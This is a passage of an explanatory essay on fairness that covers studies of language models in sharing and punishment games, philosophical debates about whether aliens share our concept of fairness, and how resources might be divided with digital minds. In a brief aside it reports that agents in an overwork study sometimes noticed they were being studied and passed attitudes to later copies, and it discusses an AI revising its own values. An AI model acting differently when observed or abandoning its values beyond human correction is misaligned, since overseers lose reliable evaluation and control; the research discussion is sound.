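Here $1-p$ is what the model keeps, $1-2p$ is the gap between the two players, and $\alpha$ is how much the gap matters. Giving away one more cent costs one cent but narrows the gap by two, so it is worth doing if $\alpha$ is more than a half. Most of the models had an $\alpha$ between about 1.5 and 3.7, but Maverick's was about 0.17. The human estimates that Cook and colleagues cite are below a half. Some people care about the gap much more than others, so not everyone keeps everything, but people usually give less than half, as the Danish students in the hunger experiment did.

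Small changes of wording had large effects on some models. Llama 4 Scout recommended offering about 1% of the pot when it advised another player, but offered about 45% when it was the player. Mistral Small 3.1 recommended about 1% as an adviser and offered 44% when assigned the role of "Player A". The models may have treated advising as helping a client win, as a human lawyer might. But Scout's advice would give a very different impression of its fairness judgments than its own offers would.

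Some of the models also seem to have mistaken the game for the ultimatum game. Phi-4 justified an offer of 40% by saying that people commonly accept offers of 40% to 50%. That is a good reason in the ultimatum game, but here a refusal would have given Phi-4 the whole pot. Gemma 3 made the same mistake with a selfish offer, giving next to nothing and counting on the other player to accept it.

### Punishing unfair splits

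*Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models would give up points to punish someone who had treated another person unfairly. One player divides 30 points with a second. An observer with 10 points can then give up a set number of them, from 0 to 9 depending on the round, to reduce the first player's earnings to zero. The researchers compared 1,017 people with 4,068 runs of GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, with each run matched to one person.

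The models punished more often than people did. The odds of punishing were about 12 times as high for o3-mini as for people, and about 45 times as high for DeepSeek-R1. People punished more as the split became more unequal, and less as punishing became more expensive. The models punished 16–14 splits much more often than 15–15 splits, and about as often as 20–10 splits. Cost generally affected the models' decisions less, and GPT-3.5 even punished more when punishing cost more.

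Punishment didn't make the players more equal, because it took away all the first player's points and left the second player's unchanged. After a 16–14 split, it turned a gap of 2 points into a gap of 14. Even a 20–10 split became 0–10, which is just as unequal. So the models weren't applying the equality rule to the final result. They behaved as if any unequal split deserved punishment, however small the gap.

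Liu and colleagues also asked the observers to rate how pleasant and how intense their emotions were. Both people and models punished more when they had to give these ratings, and the effect was larger for three of the four models than for people. The ratings don't show that the models felt anything.

### Effort, luck and need

Very few published studies have had a language model divide earnings between two workers, as the human spectators did. *Fair Like Us?*, the study closest to a direct comparison, leaves out effort, and the money games involve no work.

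*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) comes closer, but the model only advises a person, who decides how much of a winner's money to give to the loser without knowing for sure whether the winner earned it or got lucky. In one conversation, with a 25% chance that luck had decided the result, the person wants to give the loser 50 cents because the winner tried harder and played well. The AI calls this a clear and consistent position. A model that repeats people's views back to them like this might sound like a meritocrat to one person and an egalitarian to the next, so its advice would reveal little about how it would divide the money itself.

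Researchers could compare models with people by giving models the six-dollar decision from the American and Norwegian experiment, which already has human results for both luck and productivity. The experiment may be in the models' training data, so changing the story and the amounts would help. A new version could also test the need rule by describing one of the workers as ill.

*Does overwork make agents Marxist?*, a 2026 report, studied what happens when the AI does the work. It covered 3,680 sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The researchers told each model that it was "Worker C" in a team of four and had to summarise a technical document. Half the sessions were easy. In the rest, the manager rejected adequate work through five or six rounds without explaining what was wrong. Afterwards, the researchers told the model that the team's credits had been divided equally,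 by performance, by coin flip, or with more for a system that a human operated. They also varied how polite the manager was and whether workers who performed poorly risked being shut down and replaced.

The models then filled in a survey of political attitudes. After the grinding work, they were more likely to question the legitimacy of the system, though the shift was only about 2% to 5% on a seven-point scale. The effect was largest for Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a Cohen's $d$ of about 0.6. Claude was also the only model that became noticeably more supportive of redistribution and trade unions.

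How the team divided the credits made no big difference. If the models reacted to their own pay as people react to other workers' pay, dividing credits by coin flip should have bothered them more than dividing them by performance. But the survey asked about society in general, not whether Worker C's pay was fair, and a model has nothing to spend credits on. The study also can't separate the effects of hard work from those of bad treatment, because the grinding sessions involved both.

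The researchers suggest that the models were taking on the role of an overworked employee, which is common in the human writing they were trained on. One reader of the report agreed, but objected to comparing this with class consciousness because a model has no body, wages or livelihood to defend. The role could still matter, because when models wrote notes for later copies of themselves, those copies picked up some of the attitude even if their own work was easy. The models sometimes noticed that they were in a study, which may also have affected their answers.

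### Why the answers differ

Human writing about fairness must explain part of what the models do. The mistaken reason Phi-4 gave for offering 40% looks like it came from research on the ultimatum game. But text alone doesn't easily explain why Phi-4 shares and Gemma 3 keeps everything, since both were trained on very large amounts of human writing. Even the two Llama 4 models, which come from the same developer, played quite differently.

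Another likely cause is later training, in which developers teach models to be helpful and inoffensive. Cook and colleagues think this may tilt models towards answers that look fair, which would help explain the even splits. It doesn't explain why most models never gave up anything for another pirate, which would also have looked nice. A direct test would be to give one model the same task before and after this training.

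The evidence that wording matters is stronger, because researchers changed the wording while keeping the model the same. Scout became generous when it was the player instead of the adviser, GPT-4o found the equal division when it could choose from a list, and models punished more when they had to rate their emotions. People are sensitive to wording too. They accepted their treasure 73% of the time when asked whether it was acceptable, but kept it only 31% of the time when asked whether to swap it. DeepSeek-R1 shifted in the opposite direction, accepting its treasure 25% of the time and keeping it 46% of the time.

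Points also have no value to the models, which could explain why the number they had to give up to punish someone had so little effect on their decisions. But that number had more effect on DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, which reason before they answer, than on the other two models, even though points are just as worthless to them. Having nothing at stake should also make it easy to be generous, yet most of the models didn't give away treasure even when it was imaginary.

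Most of these results come from models that developers have since replaced. Newer ones may well behave differently, but it is hard to predict how. In the punishment game, models that reasoned before answering behaved more like people than the others did, while in the pirates' treasure problem, stronger reasoning often made models behave less like people.

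## Would another species' word for "fair" mean the same thing?

Language models learned the word "fair" from people, so even when they judge a share differently, they are using a human word. An alien word would have its own history. Suppose some aliens use the word *glim* when they divide things. Three of them find a pie, the largest takes all of it, and the other two say that this is glim. A translator who had taken *glim* to mean "fair" would now have to decide whether that translation was wrong.

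If "fair" is the right translation of the visitors' word, they disagree with us about fairness, but if it is wrong, there may be no disagreement at all. In 1950 a billion usually had twelve zeros in Britain and nine in the United States, so a Briton and an American could argue about whether somebody was a billionaire while agreeing on how much money he had. Their argument would end as soon as they noticed that they meant different numbers. By contrast, two astronomers arguing about whether there was ever life on Mars can't settle the question by clarifying what their words mean.

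### A fixed standard

Yudkowsky thinks that beings with a different standard are talking about something else. He sets out his reasoning in several essays from 2008 and in *By Which It May Be Judged*. In steps, it goes roughly like this:

1. "Fair" can't mean "whatever everyone agrees is fair". That definition is circular, and it would work just as well for an invented word like "fzeem".
2. So people who argue about fairness must have some particular standard in mind, even if they can't state it.
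3. What a standard implies about a situation doesn't depend on whether anyone accepts it, just as 7 × 13 is 91 whether or not anyone believes it.
4. So Zaire's refusal to accept thirds has no effect on whether thirds are fair.
5. A being that follows a different standard isn't mistaken about ours and doesn't dispute it.

Step 2 is the main concern, because people might have several standards in mind. Yudkowsky says that people who seem to disagree about fairness may have misapplied a standard they share or have the facts wrong (one of them may think there are two pies). They may also attach the word to different standards, in which case he thinks they want different things rather than disagree. By this test, a Norwegian and a Chinese spectator who divide a lottery prize differently may not be disagreeing about fairness. One reader who doubted that all humans share a standard worried about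 having to reconcile several equally valid moralities.

Yudkowsky invented the Pebblesorters to show what a different standard would look like. They care above all about sorting pebbles into correct heaps, which are those with a prime number of pebbles, but they can't explain what makes a heap correct. They approve of heaps of 7 and 19 and scatter any heap of 8. They fought a war over a heap of 1,957. The argument against it was a heap of 19 next to a heap of 103, because 19 × 103 is 1,957.

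Pebblesorters can therefore disagree with each other, and arithmetic can settle the matter. But Yudkowsky thinks they don't disagree with us. Both species can accept that a Pebblesorter "p-should" split a heap of 38 into two heaps of 19, and that this gives a human no reason to touch the pebbles. He says that humans are better than Pebblesorters, and that Pebblesorters are "p-better" than humans. He denies that this makes him a relativist, because "better" has only ever referred to the human standard.

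### Relativism under another name?

Many of Yudkowsky's readers still thought he was a relativist. One pointed out that his account also works if the two species swap places. A Pebblesorter could write the same essay and conclude, just as confidently, that human morality is p-arbitrary. Another reader defended Yudkowsky, who thanked him for getting the point. This reader said that calling Yudkowsky a relativist about morality because Pebblesorters care about primes is like calling him a relativist about primes because humans care about morality.

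Someone else answered with an example from physics. Suppose a spaceship left five years ago by Earth's clocks and one year ago by its own. We could define "time" as time on Earth and tell the passengers that only one "s-year" has passed. Time would then no longer count as relative, but only because of how we had defined the word. This is a good objection to Yudkowsky's refusal of the label. It is a weaker objection to the rest of his account, since both clocks work properly and neither is a faulty measure of the other's time. He can't give the Pebblesorters a reason to change, but he doesn't claim to have one.

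Other readers thought that "fair", like "delicious", needs an "according to whom", since nobody expects a food to be delicious apart from anyone's taste. A defender replied that English speakers don't use "fair" that way, and that disagreement doesn't make a question subjective, since people also disagree about the age of the Earth. The critic answered that people can think something is objective and be wrong. He suggested replacing the word, where it causes trouble, with "equally by weight" or "equally by desire". That would make it clearer what Yancy and Zaire each want, but they would still have to divide one pie. Another reader noted that people with different tastes can each arrange their own surroundings, but any resource has to go to one or the other.

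Some readers objected that the account failed to deal with exactly this. One argued that the whole point of morality is to arbitrate between groups with different interests, and that without a common standard the side with the bigger guns will win. Another imagined humans and Pebblesorters fighting over the galaxy and asked how it would help to tell them that each side was doing what it ought, or p-ought, to do. Yudkowsky replied that a conflict doesn't have to be a disagreement. Humans and natural selection push toward different outcomes, for example, but nobody tries to change that by arguing with natural selection.

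That reply works better for morality in general than for fairness. The two species could bargain over the galaxy, as H and M did over their unit. If they agreed on a rule for dividing things between them, they would presumably need a word for following it. Both species would use that word much as humans use "fair".

In *LessWrong on morality and logic*, the philosopher Pigliucci (2013) largely agreed with Yudkowsky, including that thirds are fair. He objected only to the claim that morality is logic "all the way down". Logic needs axioms, and he argued that the axiom that conscious life matters more than paperclips comes from the biology of conscious social animals, not from logic or physics. One reader thought the two men hardly disagreed, since Yudkowsky could say that biology explains why humans care about this moral standard and logic determines what it implies. Pigliucci replied that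 this role for biology is inconsistent with saying "all the way down".

The reader's version seems the most sensible. It also makes it more plausible that aliens could share our idea of fairness than the Pebblesorters suggest, because Pigliucci extends his point to "relevantly similar beings" elsewhere in the universe. Social animals on another planet might have similar axioms, and their word for "fair" might then mean much the same as ours.

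### Moral Twin Earth

In the early 1990s the philosophers Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons published a thought experiment that makes Yudkowsky's step 5 hard to accept. They adapted it from Hilary Putnam's story about Twin Earth, a planet where the clear liquid in the lakes and taps is a chemical other than H₂O. People there use "water" to mean that chemical, so if one of them says "water isn't H₂O", they aren't disagreeing with us.

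Horgan and Timmons asked what happens if we replace "water" with "right". Some philosophers think that "right" refers to whatever property of actions causes people to praise them. *Moral Twin Earth* (2011), a blog post that summarises the argument, uses the property of maximising happiness as its example. On Moral Twin Earth, society is very similar to ours, but a different property guides praise and blame. The theory implies that "right" refers to different things in the two societies, so they don't disagree about what is right. But it seems obvious that they do, so Horgan and Timmons conclude that the theory is wrong.

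Their target was naturalist moral realism, the view that moral facts are a kind of natural fact and hold whatever anyone thinks of them. According to *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*, many philosophers think the objection is fatal to any version of this view that it applies to. In *Goodness and Moral Twin Earth*, Freiman lists several other theories that the objection threatens. Yudkowsky's account isn't on the list, but it has the feature the objection targets, because it makes each species' word refer to a different standard.

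The same story works for fairness. Suppose that people on Earth use "fair" for shares in proportion to hours worked, which gives the three bakers 6, 4 and 2 of the 12 slices, while people on Twin Earth use it for shares in proportion to bodily need, which gives them 2, 4 and 6. In both places, people use the word to settle quarrels and shame the greedy, and they give up slices because of it. If a Twin Earth visitor told A that taking six slices was unfair, A would hardly dismiss the complaint as being about *twin*-fairness.

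Yudkowsky reaches a different answer from Horgan and Timmons partly because their examples differ. Yudkowsky's Pebblesorters use "correct" for heaps of pebbles, which humans have no moral views about, while the people of Horgan and Timmons's Moral Twin Earth use their word for the same purposes as we use ours. The translation of *glim* therefore depends on how the visitors with the pie use it. If small visitors complain when the pie isn't *glim*, and large ones give up food to make it so, the translator should probably keep "fair" in the dictionary and conclude that the visitors have a different view of fairness. If they say *glim* only when somebody does something impressive, the translator should remove "fair" as its translation.

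Philosophers have several replies. *Return to Moral Twin Earth* (2002) argues that the story leaves out too much, and that the sense of disagreement fades once someone fills in the details. It also proposes that the two societies' moral judgments could be about different things while their final decisions about what to do still conflict. On that view, A and the visitor could both be right about what they call fair and still clash over who gets the slices. Others deny that there is any disagreement, a response Rubin discusses in *Biting the Bullet on Moral Twin Earth*. Jorn Sonderholm argued that people's intuitions about the story are unreliable, and Horgan and Timmons defended those intuitions in *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*.

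The argument depends heavily on what "we" would say about the story. But Wisdom (2021), in *A dose of reality for moral twin earth*, noted that nobody had tried to test the argument's core assumption in nearly thirty years.

*Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) describes a problem that remains even if both societies speak truly. It imagines a visitor to Moral Twin Earth who knows everything about both standards but still has to decide which one to consult. A human who knew exactly which divisions of a pie were fair and which were glim would face the same choice before cutting it. Neither word would help much, because people use each one to recommend its own standard.

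A moral realist thinks there is a further fact that could settle the question. If some things are fair regardless of what any species thinks, the visitors could be mistaken about the pie, and so could we, just as either species could be mistaken about the age of its planet.

### Rules that would disgust us

The philosopher Michael Ruse and the biologist Edward O. Wilson denied that there are any such facts. In *Moral Philosophy as Applied Science* (1986), they argue from the way minds develop. They think genes make people learn some things more easily than others, and they call these inherited biases *epigenetic rules*. One of their examples comes from the Dani of New Guinea, who had very few words for colours. Researchers taught new colour terms to two groups of volunteers. The group whose terms matched the four basic hues of human vision learned them about twice as fast as the other group,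 whose terms fell between those hues.

Ruse and Wilson think moral learning works in a similar way. Their argument about other species has four steps:

1. Moral principles grow out of a species' epigenetic rules.
2. Those rules are products of the species' own genetic history.
3. Different intelligent species have different histories, so their moral principles will probably differ too.
4. There is no need to suppose that any principles exist outside all species, because people would go on thinking about right and wrong as they do even if none existed.

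Ruse and Wilson imagine intelligent aliens who feel certain that it is right to eat each other, kill their parents and eat each other's faeces. Darwin's bee-people, who believe they have a sacred duty to kill their brothers, are a similar case. Ruse and Wilson add that even if external moral truths existed, we would have no reason to think that evolution had led us to them, and perhaps those truths require cannibalism. They don't conclude that each person may choose a private morality, because humans share most of their epigenetic rules.

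Ruse and Wilson also claim that nobody can translate one species' moral code into another's, which is hard to reconcile with their own example. Readers can easily understand that the aliens consider cannibalism a duty. To call the aliens' rules moral, Ruse and Wilson have to assume that the aliens have something recognisable as a sense of duty, which is most of what a translator would need.

Fairness also fits their argument less well than food taboos do. They suggest that philosophers' emphasis on fairness comes from reciprocal altruism, in which animals help others and get help in return. A species wouldn't need to descend from savanna apes to benefit from this arrangement, so step 3 gives less reason to expect strange rules about sharing than about corpses.

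### Street's dilemma

Step 4 is only the claim that we can do without moral truths. In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, the philosopher Street (2006) goes further and argues that realists can't explain how we would ever have come to know them. Her premise is that natural selection has enormously influenced human values. If we had evolved like lions, males might feel that they ought to kill other males' cubs, and females might not hold it against them. A realist who accepts this has to explain how that influence relates to the moral truth, and Street thinks both possible answers fail.

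The realist might say that evolution shaped our values without any relation to the truth. Street compares this to sailing for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides decide the course. The boat might arrive, but only by luck. A realist could answer that people can correct their values by thinking critically about them. Street replies that people can only test a value against their other values, which evolution also shaped.

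The realist might instead say that evolution led us towards the truth, because ancestors who recognised moral truths left more descendants. Street treats this as a scientific hypothesis and thinks a simpler one is better. On the simpler hypothesis, people who felt they should return favours did better because they returned favours, whether or not it was true that they should. The simulation of partner choice illustrates this for fairness, because proportional shares evolved in it although nothing in the program specified which shares were really fair.

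The simpler hypothesis also explains values that many people now reject, such as the feeling that outsiders deserve less. A realist who thinks evolution tracked the truth needs a separate explanation for those.

Street concludes that what is valuable depends on the attitudes of those who value it, but they can still make mistakes. In her example version, a judgment about someone's reasons is true if that person would still hold it after making all their values and beliefs fit together. Suppose the visitors with the pie also believe that size is pure luck and that luck should never decide who eats. Their view that the largest should take everything might then be wrong by their own standards. If instead the view fits everything else they believe, a human could oppose them but couldn't show that they had made an error.

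Street also considers a theory on which our actual attitudes fix what "good" means, so the word would keep its meaning even if those attitudes changed. Other creatures' attitudes could fix the meaning of their word in the same way, and the two species would then be talking about different things. She doesn't count this as realism, since neither side could accuse the other of a mistake. Yudkowsky's theory looks very similar, though he says he is interested in the standard itself, not in how the word attaches to it. Her test for realism is whether creatures with another standard are missing anything, and the Pebblesorters lack only an interest in our standard, so his theory doesn't pass either.

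### Does the origin of a belief matter?

Street's dilemma is the best-known *debunking argument* about values, meaning an argument that a belief loses support because its cause has nothing to do with its truth. Philosophers often reply that where a belief came from doesn't settle whether it is true. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, use an example adapted from the philosopher Richard Joyce to explain what such an argument can and can't do. In it, you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then discover that somebody gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. You haven't learned that the belief is false, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it.

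One kind of baobab does grow wild in Australia, and anyone who has taken the pill can look this up. Fairness is harder to check, because evolved humans wrote every reference book we have on it. So a debunking argument can't show that thirds are unfair, but it does raise the question of what other grounds we have for thinking they are fair.

Realists have also attacked the dilemma directly. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the three main objections to the idea that evolution tracked moral facts all fail. Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, argues that the dilemma poses no new problem for realists, whether a particular moral claim is true or false. If the claim is true, they can accept the first half of the dilemma, and if it is false, they can accept the second.

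Another common reply is that the argument proves too much. *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011), a handout for a Harvard course, presents the objection that if the argument defeats realism about reasons for acting, it also defeats realism about reasons for believing. Many people find it much harder to accept that our reasons for believing depend on our attitudes than that our reasons for acting do. Street thinks her argument does extend to reasons for believing, so she doesn't treat this as a refutation.

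Meeting aliens might not settle the dispute. If they had evolved independently and still thought that three finders should get a third each, a realist could say that both species had discovered the same moral truth. Street could answer that both had faced the same bargaining problem, and that dividing equally is a good way to avoid a fight. The more useful a rule is, the weaker the evidence for realism when two species agree on it. Agreement on a moral belief with no practical use would be better evidence, but such beliefs are hard to find, and we would need one that the aliens also held.

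### Giving evolved values to an AI

Dale and Saad ask what this means for people trying to give AI systems human values. If a sweeping debunking argument were correct, developers would have no values they could justify giving to an AI. Telling it to follow whichever moral theory is true wouldn't solve the problem, because choosing that instruction is itself a value judgment. They don't endorse the sweeping argument, and they call the standing of debunking arguments "extremely controversial". But they think developers should take these arguments into account, because even a doubtful argument can reasonably make someone less confident.

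The problem remains even if Street is right that values depend on attitudes. Suppose someone believes that wasting food is always wrong, but would give up the belief after learning how it evolved and thinking it over. On a view like Street's, the facts about evolution are then evidence that the belief is false. People might also give up some fairness intuitions after this kind of reflection. A person who learned that people resent idlers because idlers made poor hunting partners might or might not stop resenting a machine that does no work.

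Many people would rather leave the choice of an AI's values to a fair procedure, such as a vote or some way of combining everybody's preferences, than make it themselves. Dale and Saad point out that ideas about fair procedures may have evolved too, because they helped people cooperate, and that this could affect which procedure is really fair. Deciding whose preferences count raises the same difficulty. If people leave out digital minds only because their ancestors never had any to cooperate with, they may have no good reason for doing so. Xannon's plan to average everyone's idea of fairness would run into both problems, since someone would first have to decide whether averaging is fair and whose ideas to include.

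A more practical reason for an AI to adopt human rules of fairness is that it needs to divide things among people in ways they will tolerate. Debunking arguments hardly weaken this reason. Evolution may explain why people tolerate some divisions and not others, but knowing this wouldn't make them more willing to accept the ones they reject. This reason supports using human rules with humans, but not with beings who would tolerate different divisions.

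An AI might also come across debunking arguments by itself and change its values in response. Dale and Saad say that hiding the arguments probably wouldn't work, because a capable system could reconstruct them or notice that someone had removed them. Training it to accept every such argument would be worse, because a system that had correctly learned to give up prejudice against outsiders might then give up the belief that friends and family matter. It could also construct a debunking argument about its own values, since it would know that humans had shaped them, often for reasons unrelated to truth.

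They think it is safer for an AI to change its values too little than too much, since people may be able to correct a system that is slow to change. They suggest leaving decisions to a "parliament" of AIs with different outlooks, which could act only when most or all members agreed. As a test, they propose giving three copies of GPT-4 different moral theories, then showing them made-up evidence that the belief that early death is bad comes purely from evolution. The three would vote on whether to kill a person in return for a slightly larger budget. If killing requires a unanimous vote, the parliament passes the test when at least one copy votes against it.

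Dale and Saad admit that the scheme suits only situations where doing nothing is fairly safe, which rules out driving on a motorway. The members would also have to differ in more than the theories they argue for. Three copies of one model have learned from the same human text, so an argument that misleads one could easily mislead all three.

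## Applying human fairness judgments to beings with different bodies

A vet who cares equally about a horse and a cat doesn't give them the same dose. *Equal consideration* means giving the same weight to the same interest, whoever has it, while *equal portions* means giving everyone the same amount of something. Human bodies are similar enough that the two usually lead to similar divisions. Where bodies differ more, equal portions may be a poor way to apply equal consideration, and then only the application has to change, not the principle. A principle itself fails if, for some bodies, it gives no answer or one that its own supporters can't accept.

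### Equality of what?

In *Equality of What?*, the economist Sen (1979) asks what egalitarians want people to have equal amounts of. It could be goods, such as food or income, or welfare, meaning happiness or satisfied desires. Sen prefers *capability*, meaning what a person can do, such as get enough nourishment, move about or take part in community life.

Suppose a human and a much larger visitor share 12 slices of pie. The human needs two slices to stay healthy and the visitor needs ten. But the human won't be content with fewer than eight, while the visitor is content with four, even though eating so little makes it waste away.

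| What they have equally | Human | Visitor |
|---|---|---|
| Goods | 6 | 6 |
| Welfare (both are just content) | 8 | 4 |
| Capability (both can stay healthy) | 2 | 10 |

Sen's example is a disabled person who needs help to get around. Giving everyone equal goods would make no allowance for the disability. Equalising welfare would get him help only if he were unhappy, and he might have "a jolly disposition" or expect a reward in the afterlife. Sen thinks he has a claim to help even if he is happy, because he can't do something basic. Sen also criticises Rawls for measuring advantage by goods such as income and liberties, when people's needs vary with health, climate and body size.

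Capability seems the best of the three standards for the visitor, but humans wrote the list of basic capabilities. The ability to move about doesn't matter to a creature that lives rooted in one spot. Sen says that the importance of each capability depends on the society, and with aliens it would depend on the species too. We could draw up a separate list for rooted creatures, but we couldn't use it to judge whether a human who can't walk is worse off than a rooted creature that can't flower. So we could still care about what goods do for each being, but we couldn't measure it the way we do for humans.

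### The finder who splits in two

Before anyone can divide a pie equally, somebody has to count the claimants. One reader asked Yudkowsky why Zaire doesn't divide himself in half, collect a quarter of the pie with each half, and then merge back together. Before the split, Zaire is one of three claimants and gets 1/3. Afterwards he is two of four and gets 2/4, which is the half he wanted all along. If he splits into $k$ pieces, his total share is

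$$\frac{k}{k+2}$$

so ten pieces would get him five sixths of the pie.

The same reader suggested that Zaire might bring his dog and claim a share for it. That is a better argument, because the dog will still be there after the meal and may be hungry. The merged Zaire has one stomach and one life for the pie to improve, as he did before. His trick creates another claim but no new interest, so equal consideration still gives him a third, and only dividing by headcount gives the wrong share.

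The fair division is harder to determine if the halves never merge. Suppose each half grows into a complete Zaire, and after three rounds of splitting there are eight of them. If they share the original Zaire's claim to a 12-slice pie, each gets half a slice while Xannon and Yancy get four each. That is hard on eight hungry beings, and the later ones had no say in the earlier splits. If all ten share the pie equally, each gets 1.2 slices, and Xannon and Yancy each lose 2.8 slices because Zaire split.

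Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, raise the same problem for *digital minds*, meaning machine minds with experiences and desires. Anyone with enough hardware can copy software quickly. In a town of 100 voters, a digital mind that made 100 copies of itself would control 101 votes against the other voters' 99.

Shulman and Bostrom suggest asking what humans would do if they had the same ability. They think people would change the constitution so that elections didn't depend on who could afford the most clones, for instance by making the creator share one vote with the copies. If people could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, they would probably limit reproduction too, perhaps by requiring parents to get a permit or set aside enough money for the child's needs in advance.

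Sharing one vote among an original and its 100 copies makes sense on the first day, when all 101 think alike. Shulman and Bostrom say it may be unclear whether an exact copy is a new person or the same person running in a second place. After twenty years of separate lives, the copies might disagree about everything, and it would be hard to justify giving each of them only 1/101 of a vote. Requiring money for the copies' support in advance avoids this problem, because it settles who will provide for them before they exist. But it also restricts the freedom to reproduce, which many people consider a right.

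If persons can be copied, "one person, one vote" can still work, but only with a rule about who may create new persons. Human democracies have mostly managed without such a rule because a new person takes about eighteen years to become a voter.

### Equal interests on any planet

Anyone who counts interests instead of individuals must decide whose interests count. In Nautilus' *Do Aliens Have Inalienable Rights?* (2017), the Australian philosopher Peter Singer argues that the same amount of suffering is equally bad whatever the sufferer's species or home planet. He asks his students whether scientists would have been right to kill and dissect E.T., the stranded alien in Steven Spielberg's film, for extremely interesting research. They all say no. Singer concludes that moral concern can't be limited to humans. He doesn't think it can depend on high intelligence either, because that would exclude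 human infants.

By contrast, Peters's *Cutting the Ethical Pie for Engaging ETI* sorts aliens by intelligence into inferiors, peers and superiors. Humans would owe peers equality and dignity, and should protect less intelligent aliens from suffering. This protection would take priority over exploiting them but would not entirely rule exploitation out. One problem is that a much more intelligent species could apply this scheme to us.

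Singer's principle is hard to apply to creatures very unlike us. We recognise pain in animals partly because their nerves and behaviour resemble ours and partly because we share ancestors with them. Our last common ancestor with the octopus was a wormlike animal that lived 600 million years ago, and we share no known ancestor with an alien. Singer would give a strange creature the benefit of the doubt, "but with a discount for uncertainty". If there were a 30% chance that it could feel pain, an injury to it would count 30% as much as a similar injury to a human. The discount would be largest for the creatures least like us, even though they might be suffering just as much, and cautious alien visitors might discount human pain for the same reason. The discount reflects the observer's ignorance, so better evidence should shrink it.

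Equal consideration may still lead to very unequal treatment. Arneson (1999), in *What, If Anything, Renders All Humans Morally Equal?*, imagines aliens that look like green slime and agrees that we should treat them as we treat humans if they are like us in the ways that matter. He notes that, on Singer's view, a rat's toothache matters as much as a child's equally painful one. Singer can still favour the child overall because the child has richer interests, such as learning arithmetic. But a genius may have richer interests than an ordinary person, and the slime might have richer interests than any genius, in which case it should get more than we do.

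### Beings that benefit more from every unit

The American philosopher Robert Nozick imagined "utility monsters", which gain far more from other people's sacrifices than those people lose. Shulman and Bostrom call such beings *super-beneficiaries* because the older name is insulting. They define them as superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being, and think digital minds could become super-beneficiaries in several ways. A mind running a thousand times faster than a brain would fit a thousand years of experience into one year. Engineers could remove the boredom that dulls human pleasures. They could also give a mind desires that are very easy to satisfy, such as a wish that somebody press a certain red button at least once, though not every theory of well-being would count satisfying such desires as a benefit.

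Digital minds might also be cheap to keep. In one of Shulman and Bostrom's examples, the energy that keeps a human alive for a month would run ten digital minds for a year, so a human month costs as much as 120 digital months. Suppose one human and one digital mind share 121 units of energy, and a digital month costs one unit:

| Rule | Human's energy | Human lives for | Digital mind's energy | Digital mind runs for |
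|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal portions | 60.5 | 15 days | 60.5 | 5 years |
| Equal time | 120 | 1 month | 1 | 1 month |
| Most time in total | 0 | no time | 121 | 10 years |

Supporters of equal time and supporters of the greatest total can both claim to give the two beings equal consideration. Those who favor equal time would give each being the same benefit. Those who favor the greatest total value a month equally whoever lives it, so they would give resources to the being that gains more months from the same amount.

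Sen found the same split among humans. In his example, a "pleasure-wizard" gets twice as much utility from any income as a disabled person does. Utilitarians, who want the largest total utility, would give the wizard more money, so the disabled person would have less money and also get less utility from any given amount. Utilitarianism can also favour equal shares. If each extra slice of cake adds less utility than the one before, total utility is largest when everyone's next slice would add the same amount. Among people who enjoy cake in the same way, that means equal shares. Sen calls this "egalitarianism by serendipity", and it no longer holds when people enjoy cake differently.

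Equal consideration still applies in this case, but it is incomplete. It rules out ignoring either party but doesn't settle whether we should spread benefits or maximize them. Maximizing fails as a rule for anyone who adopted it because it seemed to treat people equally, though a committed utilitarian might keep it and accept the result. Shulman and Bostrom describe that result as transferring everything to the super-beneficiaries and letting humanity die out once it is no longer useful.

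Equal time protects the human only while there are few digital minds. With $n$ of them sharing the 121 units, everyone gets

$$\frac{121}{120+n}$$

months. If there are 12,000, the human gets about seven hours. A basic income would run into the same trouble, since equal payments would fall below what a human needs to live on as the minds multiplied.

*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Shulman and Bostrom confuse a single being that outweighs a human with many beings that do so together. The objection is fair, and the distinction affects what we should do. Twelve thousand hungry humans would also leave each other very little, so large numbers pose the same problem as Zaire's copies. Limits on copying might solve that problem, but they wouldn't help against a single mind that gets 120 times as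 much from every unit.

Shulman and Bostrom propose a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99% of all resources and humans get 0.01%. A utilitarian would find this almost as good as giving the super-beneficiaries everything. Humans might find it more than 90% as good as having everything themselves, because advanced technology would create so much wealth. If total wealth grew a millionfold, 0.01% of it would be a hundred times what humanity has now.

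This looks like an excellent deal, but it doesn't follow from any of the rules in the table. Shulman and Bostrom defend it as a way to avoid conflict and to hedge against picking the wrong moral theory. They compare it to protecting minorities that are expensive to support, such as the elderly, white rhinos and the British royal family.

Designers might build digital minds that want to uphold the deal, to make it last. Shulman and Bostrom admit that engineering children to agree with their parents would trouble many people. They reply that a programmer has to give a new mind some preferences, whereas parents can leave a child's genes alone. That is a reasonable defence of giving a mind preferences, but it doesn't show that the mind's share is fair. A mind built to be content with its share is like Sen's cheerful disabled person, whose good mood didn't cancel his claim.

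### Treating aliens as they wish

The Golden Rule tells people to treat others as they would like others to treat them, which leaves humans to decide what is good for somebody else. *Xenology* quotes versions of it from Seneca, the *Mahabharata* and a Sioux prayer. In 1956 Andrew Haley, an American lawyer, warned a space congress in Rome that the rule might not work with other forms of existence, *Time* reported. He proposed letting the aliens decide what is good for them: "We must treat them as they desire to be treated." He called the law of such dealings *metalaw*.

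Haley feared that humans could destroy aliens by offering them what humans like. A host who pumped warm, oxygen-rich air into the guest room might kill a visitor from a cold planet without oxygen. But a sensible follower of the Golden Rule would also avoid this, because people who don't want their hosts to guess what they can breathe should ask their own guests. Up to this point, Haley has improved how the Golden Rule is applied without replacing it.

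Freitas (1977), in *Metalaw and Interstellar Relations*, points out that we can't learn what aliens want without some contact, and that contact may damage their society. If they don't want to be contacted, we would find out too late. This makes Haley's rule hard to follow but doesn't show that it is wrong.

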